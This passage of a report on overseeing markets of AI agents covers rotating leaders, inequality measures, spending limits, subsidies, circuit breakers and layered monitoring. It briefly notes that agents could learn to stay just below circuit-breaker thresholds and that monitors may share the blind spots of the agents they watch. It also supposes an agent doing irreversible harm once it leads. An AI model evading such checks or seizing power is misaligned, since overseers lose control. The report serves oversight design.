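Suppose each leader in the example drops to the bottom after its three weeks and the other three agents move up one place. The squared changes in rank after three weeks add up to 12 (9 + 1 + 1 + 1), so the correlation between the old and new rankings is −0.2. It is −0.6 after six weeks, −0.2 after nine and 1 after 12. A permanent order would give a correlation of 1 at every interval, and random reshuffling would give about 0 on average. Comparing several intervals therefore shows that there is a cycle and how long it lasts.

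Overseers should rank agents by who wins conflicts, because income can be a poor guide to power. In the fixed-rank model with partner choice, the weakest agent earned the most and the strongest remained dangerous. An overseer who ranked those agents by income would have watched the weakest agent instead of the strongest.

Income is still useful for comparing inequality at one moment with inequality over time. Suppose the leader earns 70 a week and the other three agents earn 10 each. The Gini index for any single week is 0.45, whether or not the leader ever changes. If each agent leads for three weeks of a 12-week cycle, each earns 300, and the index for the whole cycle is 0. If one agent leads throughout, it earns 840 and the others 120 each, and the index stays at 0.45. The measurement period has to cover at least one full cycle, because the two populations have the same incomes over the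 first three weeks.

A third measure is how many interactions across the whole population follow the norm. Leaders alone are a biased sample, since they are the agents most likely to gain by breaking it. An overseer should also check whether the same agents keep breaking it. In the rank cycle, a few agents are breaking the host-guest norm at any given time, but each eventually returns to it. If the same few agents break a norm month after month, they may have become too strong for it to restrain them.

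| Pattern | Rank correlation | Inequality over a long period | Who breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating leaders | Falls, then returns towards 1 after a full cycle | Much lower than at one moment | A changing minority |
| Permanent leader | Near 1 at every interval | About the same as at one moment | Often the same agents |
| Random changes | Near 0 once ranks have reshuffled | Much lower than at one moment | No lasting pattern |
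| Very slow cycle | Near 1 so far | About the same so far | The same agents so far, while their partners leave |

All these measures depend on what counts as one agent. If A, B, C and D all belong to the same company, the lead passes between agents but the company always keeps it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends preventing any agent, owner of agents or group of agents from gaining outsized power and computing resources, and suggests that overseers could find the powerful ones with methods developed for social networks. An overseer should therefore calculate each measure for owners and underlying models as well as for individual agents, which requires a reliable record of who owns each agent.

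### Reducing the prize

In the hawk-dove models, the overseer could change *f*, the prize for winning a fight. When *f* is below the threshold of 0.4, ranks stop changing, but they also matter little, because a higher rank helps only in a fight. Foley and colleagues found that when *f* is this low, ranks are fixed and agents can choose partners, visitors spread almost evenly across hosts, so agents' incomes should be similar too.

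A smaller cut could have the unwelcome effect of keeping each leader on top for longer. If *f* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the strongest agents still benefit from fighting, but a strong host takes about four times as long to become aggressive, so cycles become longer. This is an inference from runs with different prizes, since Foley and colleagues never changed the prize partway through a run.

A marketplace could reduce the prize by dividing a contested order between bidders instead of giving all of it to the winner. It could also pay more to the side that gives way. When an agent decides whether to fight a hawk, all that matters is how the payoff from fighting compares with the payoff from giving way.

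### Limiting what power can buy

An overseer could also target the incumbency parameter, which measures how much a group's existing power helps it win more. In *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) left incumbency at its maximum and limited how much players could spend on power. Groups of three played the same game as in the researchers' earlier incumbency experiment.

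At full incumbency, a player's next share of power is proportional to its current share multiplied by its spending. Suppose three players start with equal power, and one spends 50 points per round while the others spend 20 each. The player spending 50 holds 56% of the power after one round and 76% after two. If all players spend the same amount, their shares don't change.

A limit therefore works if it is low enough for everyone to spend up to it, since no player can then outspend the others. With the experiment's payoffs, the highest workable limit under the researchers' formula is about 42 points, which is what a player equal to the others would choose to spend without a limit.

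The researchers tested limits of 10 and 50 points, each with 48 people, and introduced the limits after five practice matches. They compared these sessions with sessions from the year before, which had no limit.

| Spending limit | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 73% |
| 50 points | 37% |
| None | 29% |

The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. With the higher limit or no limit, players spent heavily in the first round, power became unequal and cooperation collapsed. From the eighth round on, cooperation averaged 60% with the lower limit and 15% with the higher one.

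In another version, each group voted before every match on whether to have a limit and how high to set it. About three quarters of groups chose one, and the average limit fell from 26.2 points to 0.4 as people gained experience. Groups with a limit cooperated 63% of the time, compared with 27% for groups without one. Some of this gap may arise because groups already inclined to cooperate are more likely to vote for a limit.

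Every match began with equal power, so nobody who voted had a lead to protect. An established leader would have more reason to vote against a spending limit. A limit is also better at preventing dominance than at ending it. Under the formula, a player who already has 60% of the power when the limit takes effect keeps that 60% if everyone then spends up to the limit.

Other proposals would redistribute power after agents have gained it. Reid and colleagues suggest taxes, ceilings, reallocation or a complete reset, and expect these to work best for resources that the infrastructure already tracks, such as reputation scores. For example, a marketplace could let old ratings expire. In Lozano and colleagues' model, cooperation rose when past wins faded quickly, but nobody has tested the idea on a market of AI agents.

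Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same starting budget of a virtual currency, so that all can bid equally for computing power and other shared resources. They acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more effectively. Equal starting budgets would also do little to limit later accumulation unless the operator renewed them.

### Making it easier to leave

A bully becomes isolated only if others can leave it. Overseers can make leaving easier by reducing what an agent loses when it moves. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital identities that work on any platform and signed credentials that prove, for example, that an agent completed its past transactions. An agent could then take its record to a rival marketplace instead of starting again without a reputation.

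Customers also need to know they have a reason to leave, but in Project Deal, people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their losses. An operator could show each owner how their prices compare with those in similar deals.

Very easy switching is also dangerous. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one seller lowers its price slightly and a large population of buying agents moves to it at once. The surge leads the seller to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, which then raises its price too. Leadership would rotate quickly in such a market, but the buyers might be no better off.

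Reid and colleagues recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which would give others time to respond. But a strong, late correction can make swings grow, so a delay might make the problem worse if it only postpones the same mass switch. A rule that spread the switching over several days would weaken the reaction. This is also an inference, since no experiment has compared the two rules.

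### Correcting faster

The same condition applies to the overseer. If an overseer removes a fifth of any imbalance each week, the swings shrink when the figures are five weeks old but grow when they are 12 weeks old. An overseer with old figures should therefore make smaller corrections or get newer figures.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight so that corrections can keep up with the agents. Automated overseers would watch the market continuously, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. A second automated layer could freeze an account or transaction while it gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, unusual or important cases. The researchers have not tested this design. One weakness is that the automated overseers might share the blind spots of the agents they watch, especially if both run on the same model.

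Reid and colleagues also recommend *circuit breakers*, which automatically slow or pause activity when it passes a threshold, as stock exchanges do. They advise keeping thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A circuit breaker can stop a sudden rush, but it would not detect a leader that gains power slowly without exceeding the threshold.

### Paying for good behaviour

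An overseer could also subsidise the behaviour it wants. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studies subsidies in a game where cooperators restore a shared environment and defectors degrade it. Agents also occasionally switch strategies at random, which can produce a stable cycle. An outside authority then adds a constant bonus to each cooperator's earnings.

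The effect depends on four incentives:

- *a*, to keep cooperating in a poor environment when everyone else cooperates
- *b*, to start cooperating in a poor environment when everyone else defects
- *c*, to start defecting in a rich environment when everyone else cooperates
- *d*, to keep defecting in a rich environment when everyone else defects

If *a* + *c* is greater than *b* + *d*, a large enough bonus ends the cycle. In one of the paper's examples, the four incentives are 4, 1, 3 and 3, and the equations imply a minimum bonus of about 2.3. With a bonus of 2.8, the population settles at half cooperators, and the environment stays at 96% of its richest level. Without a bonus, the environment would keep swinging around 45%.

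In the other cases, only a bonus above (*c* + *d*)/2 reliably ends the cycle. If *a* + *c* equals *b* + *d*, a smaller bonus still shrinks the environment's swings. If *a* + *c* is less than *b* + *d*, a smaller bonus can do harm. The paper's example has incentives of 2, 3, 1 and 4. According to the same equations, this population would settle without a bonus, cycle with a bonus between 0.25 and 2.5, and settle again with a bonus above 2.5.

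These bonuses are about as large as the incentives they have to overcome, and the authority must keep paying them. The model also has no ranks, so it can't be used to predict what subsidy would stop leaders from rotating. But it does give a reason not to assume that a small subsidy is harmless.

### Jumps instead of gradual change

The agents in Qian's experiment on incentives and controls also responded abruptly. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions arranged in a line. The reward rose by *g* per position, reaching 12*g* at position 12, and then declined. Agents at position 0, the target, received a control bonus instead. All agents also earned a little extra for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian did 72 runs, eight for each of nine combinations of reward and bonus.

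In all three combinations where the bonus exceeded the top reward, all 20 agents chose the target in every measured round of every run. When the top reward was larger, the agents usually gathered at or near position 12. Chance could decide the outcome when the bonus and the top reward were fairly close. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one ended almost exactly at the target.

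Qian then changed each incentive separately from that starting point. Raising the bonus by 0.5 didn't move the population towards the target, while lowering *g* by 0.5 moved it there in all eight runs. Qian presents this comparison as exploratory, and it isn't an equal test, because lowering *g* cut the top reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only 0.5. The important difference is that only lowering *g* made the bonus larger than the top reward.

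The sudden jump is partly due to the design. All the agents ran on the same model, faced the same payoffs and gained by staying together. Agents with many owners and different goals might reach their tipping points at different times, so the population would respond more gradually.

A stronger measure may work even if a weaker one has no effect. In the spending experiment, a limit of 50 points made no clear difference, but a limit of 10 changed the results greatly. It makes sense for an overseer to try several strengths, preferably on a test population first, because a measure that crosses the threshold may change everyone's behaviour at once.

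### Removing a leader or preventing turnover

The simplest response to a dangerous leader is to remove it. None of these models includes removal, so its effects can only be inferred. In the rank cycle, the second-ranked agent would immediately become first, and removal would mainly speed up the leader's fall, which was coming anyway. Where incumbency is strong, the next most powerful agent would have the best chance of taking over. An owner might also bring the removed agent back under a new identity.

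Limiting what any leader can do looks more promising than replacing leaders. In SovSim, the common pool lasted much longer under a boss who could take only a limited amount than under a king who could take everything. A new king would have had the same power to take everything.

If an overseer instead prevented turnover, the population would be easier to understand and supervise, but inequality would probably last. In the changing-rank model, agents earned similar amounts over time because none of them kept its rank. If an overseer froze the ranks partway through a cycle, the population would behave like one of the fixed-rank models, where the weakest agents earn the most if everyone can choose partners and the strongest earn the most otherwise. This is again an inference, since no one has frozen a cycle in progress.

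Turnover also has a drawback. When agents can choose partners, changing ranks cause more fights than fixed ranks, because agents discover each new bully only by losing to it.

A rotating population may also come to be led by an agent much more dangerous than the present leader. Suppose one agent in a population of 20 would do serious harm if it led. A permanent leader chosen at random has a 5% chance of being that agent. A full rotation is certain to put it in charge, though only for a twentieth of the time. The expected harm is the same in both cases if harm is proportional to time in the lead. But if a single act can do irreversible harm, rotation is far worse, because the chance that the dangerous agent leads at some point in a full cycle rises from 5% to 100%.

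Whether an overseer should protect turnover therefore depends on what a leader can do before it loses the lead. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents get human approval for irreversible or high-value transactions. If every agent had to do this, an overseer could more safely let the lead change.

### Who can act

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three tiers of governance according to the rules that interacting agents share.

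Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can record all interactions, calculate every measure described above and change the payoffs or permissions itself. Its main difficulty is that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, and agree to its rules. Each organisation can monitor and restrict only its own agents. The marketplace's operator is best placed to track the whole ranking, limit spending, impose delays or suspend an agent. Participants can also agree to report incidents and test their agents together. But the operator may have interests of its own, and it has little reason to weaken a dominant seller that brings in most of its fees.

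In *open environments*, there is no common authority, and agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure. An organisation can limit its own agents' spending and choose whom they deal with, but it can't change the rules for everyone. Reid and colleagues list detecting concentrated capability early as an unsolved problem in these environments, because nobody can watch the whole population. Sanctions are also weaker. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to be able to revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, but Reid and colleagues point out that without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been revoked.

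The report compares the missing infrastructure to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Agents have no equivalent. A standards body with government funding might be able to create one, but according to the report, none has taken on the task.

### What audits of single companies and models miss

An audit that covers only one company or model would miss most of these patterns. Suppose A, B, C and D belong to different companies, each with its own auditor. Each auditor finds that its company's agent earned 70 a week for three weeks and 10 a week for the other nine. That record would look the same if a single rival had led for all nine weeks. The auditors would need to combine their records to tell four agents taking equal turns in the lead from a market with one dominant agent.

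Overseers learn even less about turnover from testing a single model. Such tests measure the model's capability, which is only one source of an agent's power. If all four agents ran on the same model, the test result would be the same whichever agent led.

A company could test its agent against simulated rivals. Reid and colleagues consider this a weaker substitute for joint testing, because the results depend on the company's assumptions about how others have built their agents. Such tests can also become outdated within months as the real population changes.

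One proposal is that each organisation keep a signed record of its own agents' actions in a form that others can combine with theirs. To detect a rotating leader, the combined record would need to include at least the verified owner of each agent, the time of each transaction and who gained what. Companies may be reluctant to share these details with competitors. The operator of a shared marketplace already has much of this information, so it could calculate the measures itself and publish only the results.
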